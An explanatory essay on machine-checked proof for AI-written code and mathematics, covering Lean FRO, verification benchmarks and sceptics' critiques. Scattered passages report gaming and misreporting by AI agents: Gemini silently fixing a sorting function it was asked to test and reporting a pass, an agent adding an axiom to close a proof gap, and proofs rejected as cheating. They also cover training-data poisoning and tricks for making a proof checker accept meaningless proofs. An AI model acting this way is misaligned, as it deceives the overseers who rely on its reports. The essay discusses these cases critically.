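# Lean FRO and the case for trusting AI-written code and mathematics by machine-checked proof

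## What a machine-checked proof is, and the argument for trusting it unread

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Proofs about programs tend to be long, dull and full of small cases, and human readers miss errors in them. People who do this work therefore use a proof assistant, software in which they write statements and proofs so that a machine can check every step. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013, and its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics that holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

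For decades, formal verification was mainly for specialists. De Moura and others now want it to replace much of today's human review. They argue that people can rely on AI-written code and mathematics without reading it, provided a small independent program has checked a formal proof. The strength of that guarantee depends on what the program checks, which a toy example can show.

### One function, specified and proved

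Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. A specification for it requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. In Lean, the program, the specification and a proof fit in a few lines.

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
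  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `∧` means "and", and `∨` means "or". The text between the name `larger_correct` and the word `by` is the specification, and it covers every possible a and b. The last two lines are the proof, written as instructions to split the problem into the program's two branches and finish each one with `omega`, a built-in arithmetic routine. If a ≤ b, the function returns b. The result is then at least a by assumption, and it is at least b and equal to b because it is b. Otherwise the function returns a, which is larger, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped.

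Lean expands these instructions into a complete proof that spells out every logical step, then passes it to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs. The kernel checks the steps `omega` produces too, so if a bug in that routine produced a bad step, the kernel would reject the result. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, illustrates this checking with an even smaller example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. Lean accepts k = 1 as evidence that 3 is odd but rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

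So a person has to read only the three clauses. An AI could replace the program with an obscure bit-twiddling version and a 500-line proof, and the reader would still have to read only those clauses.

But the clauses need careful reading. Without the third, a function that returns a + b would pass, since the sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as each. A function that always returns a would pass without the second. The kernel would correctly accept both proofs, because each is a valid proof of a weaker statement.

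Mathematics divides in the same way, into a theorem's statement and its proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles it, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. The faulty specifications of `larger` are more dangerous because they are true and provable, but incomplete.

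The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold. For a running program, this includes the kernel, which checks the proof, the compiler, which turns the program into something a processor can run, and the runtime, which supports the program while it runs.

### Lean FRO

The Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, is the nonprofit that develops Lean. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich formed it in July 2023 under a parent nonprofit, Convergent Research, and launched it that August. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page describes a five-year mission to make Lean faster, easier to use, better documented and self-sustaining. Lean FRO employs about 20 engineers.

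Lean FRO's early backers include the Sloan and Simons foundations, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. According to Lean FRO's own history, Gerko gave $10 million in July 2025, half to Lean FRO and half to a new initiative for Mathlib. AI money followed, including a gift from Harmonic, whose model Aristotle uses Lean to verify its answers. Harmonic announced the gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July 2026 Amazon made the largest donation in the organization's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. Lean FRO's *Lean Programming Language* home page now also lists as a sponsor the Beneficial AI Foundation, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark works with.

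De Moura is Lean FRO's chief architect and also works at Amazon Web Services. He was a senior principal applied scientist there in spring 2026 and a vice president and distinguished scientist by October, when Lorica (2026) interviewed him in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

### The case for not reading the code

De Moura makes the argument most fully in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (28 February 2026). He begins with the volume of AI-written code. Google and Microsoft were then reporting that AI generated 25–30% of their new code. Anthropic had used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and no one had formally verified it. Reviewers faced with this much code stop reviewing it, and de Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on accepting every change without reading it. Review was not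 very reliable before, either. Heartbleed, a bug that one person introduced into the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of review. De Moura also considers an attacker who poisons a coding model's training data and so plants subtle flaws in every system the model touches.

He also cites a finding that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests. This is evidence that AI code needs checking, which is all the argument requires. He gives no comparable figure for human programmers, so we can't conclude from it that AI code is worse than the code it replaces.

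More testing is not a substitute for proof, because a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. If the two inputs of `larger` are 64-bit integers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and a machine trying a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. The proof covers every pair in two cases. A program can also be written to pass its tests without being correct. By de Moura's account, the Anthropic compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He grants that randomized testing would probably catch this, but for any fixed testing strategy, a sufficiently adversarial system can learn to fit the tests and nothing else.

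His other example is an encryption library that passes every test but whose running time depends on bits of the secret key, so an eavesdropper who measures the time can recover the key. Requiring a proof that the running time is constant would expose the flaw. The example supports his case less well than he suggests, because someone has to think of requiring that proof, and the proof has to be about timing on actual hardware. He says a proof platform needs specialized sublanguages for this.

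The argument rests mainly on proofs being harder to find than to check. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. He puts the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python, while de Moura speaks of a few thousand lines for a kernel. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore does not matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

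A strength of the argument is that it assumes nothing about the AI. If the statement and the checker are sound, the worst an incompetent, dishonest or compromised model can do is fail to produce a proof. Asking a second AI to review the first one's code offers no such assurance, because both may well miss the same errors.

Machine-checked proof is rare because it takes so much labour. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (a different thing from a proof kernel) that researchers had verified by 2009. The proof for its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or half a person-day of work and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. For most software, he argues, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof, and much of the cost of bugs falls on users, not on the developer who would have to pay for the proof.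 AI changes this calculation by making proofs cheaper and by producing large amounts of code that someone would otherwise have to review.

Formal proofs in mathematics now take far less time to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 human work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who led the project. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had generated in 11 days. AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary (one about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning), but padding could not account for the difference in length. For software, de Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose AI converted it to Lean and then proved that decompressing the compressed data returns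 the original.

Making proofs easy to produce would be of little use if specifications stayed hard to write. De Moura's answer is to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. In his Minnesota talk, he described writing a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI for a version that avoids deeply nested calls, together with a proof that it computes the same result. The AI produced 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. Lean FRO now works this way on Hex, a family of algebra libraries. Under its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, people write the specifications and AI agents write the programs and proofs.

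Verified components should also fit together better than tested ones. Two components can each pass their tests and still fail when combined, because their developers made different assumptions about how they would interact. De Moura argues that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is also correct, and that this advantage grows with the size of the system.

Finally, a company that sells both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest, so de Moura wants the verifier to be open source, under no single vendor's control, and small enough for outsiders to audit or rewrite. Independent kernels for Lean already exist. Lean FRO's position is a little awkward by this standard because its largest donor sells AI agents and employs its chief architect. But Lean can export a proof as data, and anyone can write a program to check it, which protects outsiders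 no matter who pays the engineers.

Kleppmann expects people to eventually stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they do not look at the machine code a compiler produces. Tegmark wants to go further. He proposes what he calls "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program along with a proof that it meets its specification, as an alternative to deploying very powerful neural networks at all. People would use the networks to discover algorithms, extract those algorithms as verified software, and run only the software. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would have him steer it; they would ask him to write the method as code and then verify the code. The plan rests on a conjecture that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge in this form. He gives no evidence for it in the talk,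 and the ordinary case for verified software does not depend on it.

### What the sceptics say

Few critics doubt that a valid proof establishes its statement, but they object that people must still trust the statement, the checker and any unproved parts around them, and that people who hear "proved correct" forget this.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, describes three kinds of failure in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025). The proof may be invalid, because the checker has a bug or because someone left in a command that makes the checker accept a step without proof. The proof may be of the wrong property. Or it may depend on a false assumption. For example, binary search finds an item only if the list is sorted, and nearly every proof about a program assumes enough memory, a working compiler and sound hardware. Wayne thinks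 checker bugs are much rarer than the other problems and includes them only for completeness. He calls bad assumptions arguably the most important source of trouble.

In 2017, before AI wrote proofs, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code of three distributed systems, each with machine-checked proofs, and ran tests on them. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*).

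AI makes part of this worse. When Wayne says of leftover shortcuts that "you really should know better", he assumes an author who wants the proof to mean something. An AI trained to get proofs accepted may produce anything that gets accepted, meaningful or not. The LessWrong essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) lists some ways to do this: defining a concept so that the theorem becomes trivial, adding a convenient axiom (a statement assumed without proof), or verifying a simplified rewrite of the program. Its writers once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately broken sorting function and asked it to test the function. Gemini repaired the function without saying so, ran the test and reported a pass. The writers still support AI-written proofs and work on them professionally, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss.

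Some requirements are hard to state formally at all. In baby steps' *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Niko Matsakis, an engineer at Amazon, gives the example of a rule that a form must display a warning "in a prominent fashion". No one is likely to write a mathematical definition of "prominent". Matsakis also argues that although AI agents are good at proofs, they sometimes take a long time over them, and developers won't bother when a mistake costs less than the proof. This is Kleppmann's own inequality, and AI makes proof worthwhile in more cases, perhaps many more, but not in all of them.

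Large programs are also harder to verify. To prove a program correct, software must first break the claim into verification conditions, the individual logical statements that need proof, and a large program produces a great many of them. In a June 2026 talk, Lean FRO admitted that generating these conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far", and that verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would be too slow and painful without a new framework, then in development. So cheap AI labour may not be enough to verify large systems.

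Mathematicians have a further worry. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself that they are true. This worry matters less for software, since people who use a compression library, for example, want their files back intact and hardly ever want to understand the library itself.

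### What de Moura concedes

De Moura accepts much of this. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, published ten days before the February essay, he wrote that someone must read the theorem statement and confirm that it says what people meant, a "human contract" that no automation can remove. In his view, a verified proof of a statement you cannot parse gives you very little. Kleppmann expects AI to translate specifications into plain language and considers the risk of mistranslation manageable, but de Moura objects that this adds a source of error exactly where correctness matters most. He is not entirely consistent, since the February essay recommends AI explanations of specifications for non-experts, though he presumably means them as a reading aid and not as a substitute. Either way, "without reading it" applies only to the program and the proof. People must still read the specification,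 and groups such as the nonprofit Atlas Computing concentrate on that human part.

He also grants that zlib is an easy target because it is a sequential program with a clean written standard, simpler than a database or a distributed system. He acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, so someone has to decide what "correct" means.

He is arguing for his own tool. In the essay he praises Lean at length, closes by inviting support for Lean FRO, and says that the barrier to verified software is no longer AI capability but "platform readiness", a claim one would expect from a platform's architect. To his credit, he also writes that if something better than Lean comes along, the mission will still have succeeded. The general argument does not depend on Lean, since Kleppmann makes it for proof assistants as a class and names Rocq, Isabelle, F* and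 Agda alongside Lean.

Supporters and sceptics therefore agree on more than the tone of their exchanges suggests, but three questions still divide them. The first is whether AI can produce such proofs for software as large and messy as what people actually run. The second is whether the statement proved, once the kernel accepts the proof, is the one people wanted. The third is whether the checker and the running program, along with the compiler and hardware underneath, are as trustworthy as the argument requires.

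## Whether AI can prove real software correct

In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published a vericoding benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks. AI models reached success rates of over 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, two verification languages that leave much of the proving to an automatic solver. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, thought that easy tasks had inflated these figures. They asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms, such as insertion into a balanced tree, and prove them correct. In Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself, no model succeeded on more than 15% of them.

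That was early in 2026. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services, had resolved all 77 statements, meaning it had proved either each statement or its negation. EasyProver starts from a fixed statement and supplies only the proof, while the earlier models had to write the program too, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

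### How EasyProver works

EasyProver runs on Anthropic's Fable 5 with no extra training. One agent starts with the statement to be proved, which it cannot edit. It can launch child agents to try different strategies or prove helper lemmas, and each child gets its own copy of the project and an empty history. Children can launch their own children. A child may spend dozens of steps on a lemma and then return only the lemma, so its failed attempts don't take up the parent's limited context. The parent receives each result as soon as it is ready and can change course while other children are still working. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. At the end, Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement, accepts or rejects the result.

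EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small Lean programming problems. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial software, it proved 588 and refuted 9. Specialized provers had previously proved at most 3%, with eight attempts at each condition. Ganguly and colleagues did not run the same model without the surrounding system, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the recursive agents and how much from a better model.

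The NTP4VC result is less decisive than it looks because someone had already specified the programs and broken the proofs into pieces, and those steps are much of the difficulty.

### Overflow, loops and mutation

Ganguly and colleagues had nearly exhausted the existing tests, so they built a harder one, Aegis. An AI agent writes solutions to competitive programming problems in Rust, a language popular for systems software. A tool called Aeneas translates each solution into Lean, and the pipeline keeps it only if the Rust and Lean versions give the same outputs on the reference tests. A second agent then writes statements about the translated program, and EasyProver tries to settle them. Given 30 minutes per statement, it proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. The rate ranged from 84% for statements about edge cases to 31% for explicit contracts, which state what a function requires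 and guarantees.

We don't know how many of the remaining statements are true. An AI wrote them, and some may be false even though random testing had already removed those with easy counterexamples. The prover might settle others with more time. Still, it scored 99.5% on one set of software tasks and 52.7% on another, so the second set clearly poses difficulties that the first does not.

Proofs about real software must account for machine arithmetic. The average of two natural numbers can always be computed as (a + b) / 2, but with 32-bit integers in Rust, a + b may be too large to store even though the average always fits. Addition in the Lean translation therefore returns either a number or a failure, and the proof must show that the failure never happens. Array lookups and divisions require similar proofs.

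Loops are harder to prove correct because the prover needs a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and no element to exceed it. If the program walks along the list and remembers the largest value so far, the proof needs a more general statement that holds for any starting value. Someone has to invent that statement, because it isn't in the specification. The proof doesn't need it when the program compares the first element with the maximum of the rest, because that proof follows the specification directly.

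Mutation adds more work. When Rust code overwrites one element of an array, the Lean version builds a new array, and the proof must show that the length and all the other elements stayed the same.

Li and colleagues concluded that an AI should plan the program and the proof together. This raised the share of solved tasks by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points across four models and three benchmarks, one of which was drawn from 108 real software libraries. They also warn that the program with the easiest proof may be a bad program. For example, searching a sorted list one element at a time is much easier to verify than binary search, but much slower.

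*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports the same difficulty in production cryptographic code. The AI provers handled case splits and simple arithmetic well, but people still had to find the loop invariants. The evidence is limited to two theorems an AI proved in February 2026 and some informal trials, and provers have improved a lot since then.

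### Whole repositories

Most software is kept in repositories of many files, whose functions depend on one another. In February 2026 the Utopia Group tested AI models on 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean repositories. The best model solved 41% when given a selection of the relevant definitions and 35% when given the raw repository.

In August, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a much more demanding test in *Vero*. They translated selected parts of 43 repositories into Lean. Thirty of the repositories were in Python and the rest in verification languages. The translated parts contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and agents cannot change the specifications. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write every function in a repository and prove every specification. In a variant that looks easier, it receives working code and writes only the proofs. A repository counts as finished only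 when every specification has a proof, because an unproved one may hide a bug.

| Model and effort setting | Finished, writing code and proofs (of 43) | Finished, writing proofs only (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 | 2 |

Ten repositories remained unsolved by any agent in either variant. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so more time would probably have helped them. AI companies have since released stronger models, but no one seems to have published Vero results for them. Ganguly and colleagues report no Vero score for EasyProver.

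In the main test, the best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories (63%). The average repository has 63 specifications, so if failures had been random, the agent would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of finishing a repository of that size. It finished as many as it did because its failures were clustered. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove, and these typically depended on the same few missing facts.

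If a bank's ledger is stored as a list of entries, proofs about deposits, transfers and closed accounts may all depend on a shared invariant that no account number appears twice. Someone has to think of the invariant, prove that every function preserves it, and store it as a lemma that the other proofs can use. Agents that finished a repository had built a library of such lemmas. In 80 of the 82 finished runs, at least one helper lemma served two or more specifications, and helpers typically made up nearly three-quarters of the proof text. When agents wrote both code and proofs, specifications that needed no helper passed 84% of the time, while those at the end of a chain of four or more helpers passed 51% of the time.

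Agents that got stuck kept working on the proof and seldom restructured the code. In the few cases where an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one, it proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 for the original code. The simpler versions were correct but slower, which is the tradeoff Li and colleagues warn about. The grader also rejected 14% of the best agent's remaining specifications as cheating.

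These results cast doubt on de Moura's statement that AI capability is no longer the barrier to verified software. A better platform can make existing lemmas easier to find and reuse, but the agents failed mainly because they did not come up with the lemmas they needed.

### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

De Moura also claims that when components meet a shared specification, their composition is "guaranteed correct by construction". In a forum thread on *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one commenter called this a mistake, arguing that two pieces of code can each satisfy their own proven properties and still interact in a way that violates a property of the whole system. Another participant suggested that "shared specification" might mean a specification for the whole system.

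If the proof of one component assumes exactly what the proof of another establishes, Lean can check that the two fit together. But this guarantees only what follows from the two specifications. A claim about a whole banking system, such as that no sequence of transfers ever creates money, needs its own statement and probably its own invariant, which every component must then preserve.

In Vero, the specifications that failed most often, 47.1% of the time, required an output to account for all the relevant inputs, which no one can establish from a single function call. Specifications that called one function repeatedly also failed more often. Merely involving another module made little difference, so the boundaries between components, where de Moura expects most bugs, were not the main obstacle to proofs. On the harder repositories, agents also broke proofs by rewriting code elsewhere. De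 Moura's claim holds once a good shared specification exists and every component meets it, but *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* goes further and says that engineers can "verify each piece independently", which Vero suggests they often can't do.

### What people have built with AI

Claude converted zlib for Lean FRO's Kim Morrison, with little guidance and no special tools. It first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, then ran that version against the library's existing test suite, and then proved the main properties. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way in February 2026. The proofs cover the new Lean program but not the widely used C library, which is connected to it only by tests, so the result is better described as a verified replacement for zlib.

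In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified existing code of a much harder kind. Their target was xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that was not designed for verification. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores at once, and has to survive power failures. They proved a theorem in Rocq about the compiled machine code. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors in response. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will respond, or that one process cannot leak data to another.

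The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which Claude agents wrote about 1.27 million and conventional tools generated the rest. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the rented machines cost extra. Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent about a thirtieth of a person-day on each line of verified code, compared with half a person-day for seL4. This comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the processor.

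The agents needed help from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who had been verifying file systems for more than ten years. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short, totaling about three times as much text as their paper. They designed the overall framework and many of the abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents kept reasoning about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories as abstractions. Agents were also poor at working out which part of a concurrent program should own which data. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to throw the work away and restate the task. One agent, stuck on a function with a bug it had not noticed, changed the operating system's code and added an axiom to fill the gap in the proof.

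Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because the theorem assumed a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

xv6 also provides a direct test of the composition claim. Two parts of the kernel could write to the serial port, and each had its own correctness proof. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to combine them, the top-level proof failed, because both parts assumed that they controlled the port. In a race between them, the port's buffer could overflow. So separate proofs did not make the whole correct, as the forum commenter would have predicted. But the conflict came to light before anyone relied on the result, which is much of what de Moura promises.

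Keeping the proof up to date took little work. Any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the compiled program and breaks proofs. This happened 26 times, and the median repair took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two prompts from a person.

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore found a similar division of labour when he verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. According to Lean FRO, the proof runs to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended patterns and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. Reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

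The next target, the protocol behind the messaging service Signal, is far more widely used. De Moura told a meeting in Paris that in April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. In slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation (2026), the protocols come first, along with models of what an attacker can do and the security properties that should hold.

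Signal Shot has earlier proofs to build on. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes proofs about the core of Signal's new code for resisting quantum computers, which run automatically whenever engineers change the code. Cryspen wrote then that verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away". Its *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) offered Signal Shot the company's tools and expertise. In June 2026 Lean FRO still presented the project as a goal and a list of ingredients, and reported no finished proof.

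### Lean's own speed limit

One of those ingredients is a faster way to step through programs inside Lean. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a small benchmark in which a program reads a number b, copies it to a, and then doubles a and subtracts b, n times over. Since 2b − b = b, every round leaves a unchanged, and the task is to prove that a equals b at the end. Lean works through the program one command at a time, updating its description of the variables after each. Every step is trivial, yet with Lean's standard framework for proof automation, doubling the length of the program more than doubled the total time.

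Lean FRO responded with SymM, a framework that gives up some flexibility for speed. For example, proof automation written in it cannot discard a known fact from a goal. In return, according to Lean's documentation, the time key operations take drops from O(n log n) to O(1), so it no longer grows with n. If n rises with the length of the program, the total time for n steps falls from roughly n² log n to n.

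The first version shipped in February 2026, according to the release notes for Lean 4.28.0 (Lean, 2026). On Erbsen's benchmark, Lean FRO measured linear growth up to n = 1,000, and de Moura (2026), in *sym interactive mode*, reports more than 4,000 program steps in under a second. A Lean FRO intern moved Velvet, a verifier built in Lean, to the new framework. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary results after the move it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three.

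Lean FRO made these measurements itself. Erbsen's program has no loops, so it needs no invariants. SymM removes the delay but does not help find the missing lemmas that stopped the agents in Vero.

Rocq has the same scaling problem. To work around it, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents wrote long, specialized proofs, which check faster than general automation, but a full build still took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An agent later ported everything to Lean. The Lean version was about half as long and compiled about five times faster, partly because the agent had tidied the proofs while porting them.

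## Whether the proved statement is the one people want

The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib, de Moura's leading example of AI-verified software, is short enough to read in full. With its names shortened, the February 2026 version looks like this:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

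Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, and `level` is the setting that trades speed against size. The assumption `h` limits the theorem to data smaller than one gigabyte. The last line guarantees that if you compress the data and decompress the result, you get no error and exactly the data you started with.

Now take these two functions:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
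def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

Both functions return their input unchanged. The theorem is true of them, and Lean can prove it in one step. So the theorem does not establish that the compressed data is shorter or follows the zlib format. It also does not cover files compressed by other programs, which a decompressor routinely has to read.

We can't fix this by also requiring the output to be shorter than the input. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so a lossless compressor must produce an output at least as long as the input in some cases. Someone has to choose a weaker requirement, such as a limit on how much the data may grow.

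The project also proves round-trip theorems for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib files, and for gzip, another format built on it, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. But a pair of functions that only copy their input would satisfy those theorems too. In de Moura's account, the link to the published format comes from the existing test suite, which the copying functions would fail, and from a readable Lean version that a person can compare with the written standard.

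Senjak (2018) had taken a more direct route in a doctoral thesis, formalizing the DEFLATE standard in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and proving that a compression algorithm is the inverse of decompression. A formal definition of the standard makes it possible to require that a compressor's output be valid DEFLATE, which rules out a compressor that just copies its input. Senjak describes the formalization as "well-tested". Its match with the standard can be tested but not proved, because the standard is written in English.

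The one-gigabyte limit was an accident. De Moura explains that it bounds the "fuel" the AI used in the proof, a step counter that guarantees the computation stops, and that the AI picked a number large enough to finish. Slides de Moura showed on 8 May still had the limit. By June, Lean FRO was presenting a version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. The new theorem is better, and the function is more useful because a cap on output protects against small malicious files that expand to fill the memory.

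A more serious gap was in the module that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had specified it or stated any theorems about it, so a bug there could not make a proof fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the project's own Lean code. But a 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes made the module request that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the listed size first.

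### Experts write faulty specifications too

CLEVER, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues published in 2025, gives a rough idea of how often careful people avoid such gaps in small programs. It has 161 programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The AI writes its own specification from the description, then has to prove it equivalent to the reference. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

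Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agent systems on all 161 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They concluded that 80 of the references were faulty. Another four tasks were impossible because of errors in other fixed parts, and in 13 the English had two defensible readings. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check by random testing had flagged only 18 tasks.

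In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of 161 tasks from start to finish. The new systems completed up to 59 under the same criterion, and between 75.2% and 96.2% of the tasks whose premises were sound. Better models and more generous time limits explain part of the increase from 1 to 59. The gap between 59 tasks and 96.2% comes largely from the references.

The function `larger`, which returns the larger of two numbers, shows why. Suppose the reference requires the result to be at least a and at least b, but omits the requirement that it equal one of them. An AI that includes all three requirements writes a better specification, but scores zero because it can't prove an equivalence that doesn't hold. An AI that makes the same omission as the reference passes. If a reference contradicts itself, no output can satisfy it, so any other self-contradictory specification is equivalent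 to it and passes.

On its first run, Claude failed to match the reference in 102 tasks. It blamed the reference in 66 of them, a different reading of the English in 22, its own specification in nine, and both specifications in one. It ran out of time on the other four. Asking for alternatives hardly helped. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, covering the readings it considered reasonable, and only 15 matched.

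This complicates de Moura's argument that proving exposes wrong assumptions because the proof gets stuck on them. That happens when a specification demands too much, but one that demands too little makes the proof easier, and Sosso and colleagues found that the references tended to err in this direction. Comparing the references with a second specification revealed these faults. This suggests checking important software by having two specifications written independently and trying to prove them equivalent.

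### How well AI writes specifications

Sosso and colleagues report that Claude produced a valid specification for 98.8% of the CLEVER tasks over its three runs. Claude did most of the validity judging itself, though the researchers inspected its work.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much lower numbers. They asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to write Rocq specifications for the 164 problems of HumanEval, which is also the source of CLEVER's tasks. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct output in a test set, about 756 per problem on average, and none of ten wrong outputs produced by deliberately broken programs. Scores ranged from 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview down to 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

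I would not read the 28% as a measure of how often the specifications were right. A model had to prove that the specification accepted each correct output, and a failure could be the fault of either the specification or the prover. The researchers also ran the correct-output tests on 164 specifications that human experts had written and cross-reviewed, and only 50 passed with the best prover. Of Gemini's own specifications, 46 passed the whole procedure, so they did nearly as well as the experts'.

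The two sets of tasks overlap heavily and the best models are only months apart, so most of the difference between 98.8% and 28% probably comes from the scoring method. AI in 2026 seems able to write reasonable specifications of small, clearly described functions. There is much less evidence about large systems, where nobody has a reference to compare with.

### Ways to catch a bad specification

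Yang and colleagues' broken programs are useful outside benchmarks too. One of their problems is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others alone. Their specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the other elements stay where they were, and that every third element be in order. Without the first requirement, a program could overwrite every third element with 0 and pass. Anyone who runs such a program against the weakened specification will see that the specification accepts an obviously wrong output. But this is still testing, applied to the specification instead of the program, so it finds only the gaps that some broken program happens to exploit.

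De Moura's suggestion of using a slow, obvious program as the specification works well for a decompressor, because a valid file has one correct result, but badly for a compressor. Many different compressed outputs are valid, and a fast compressor that had to produce the same bytes as a simple one could never compress better than it. People still have to read the slow program and agree that it is right.

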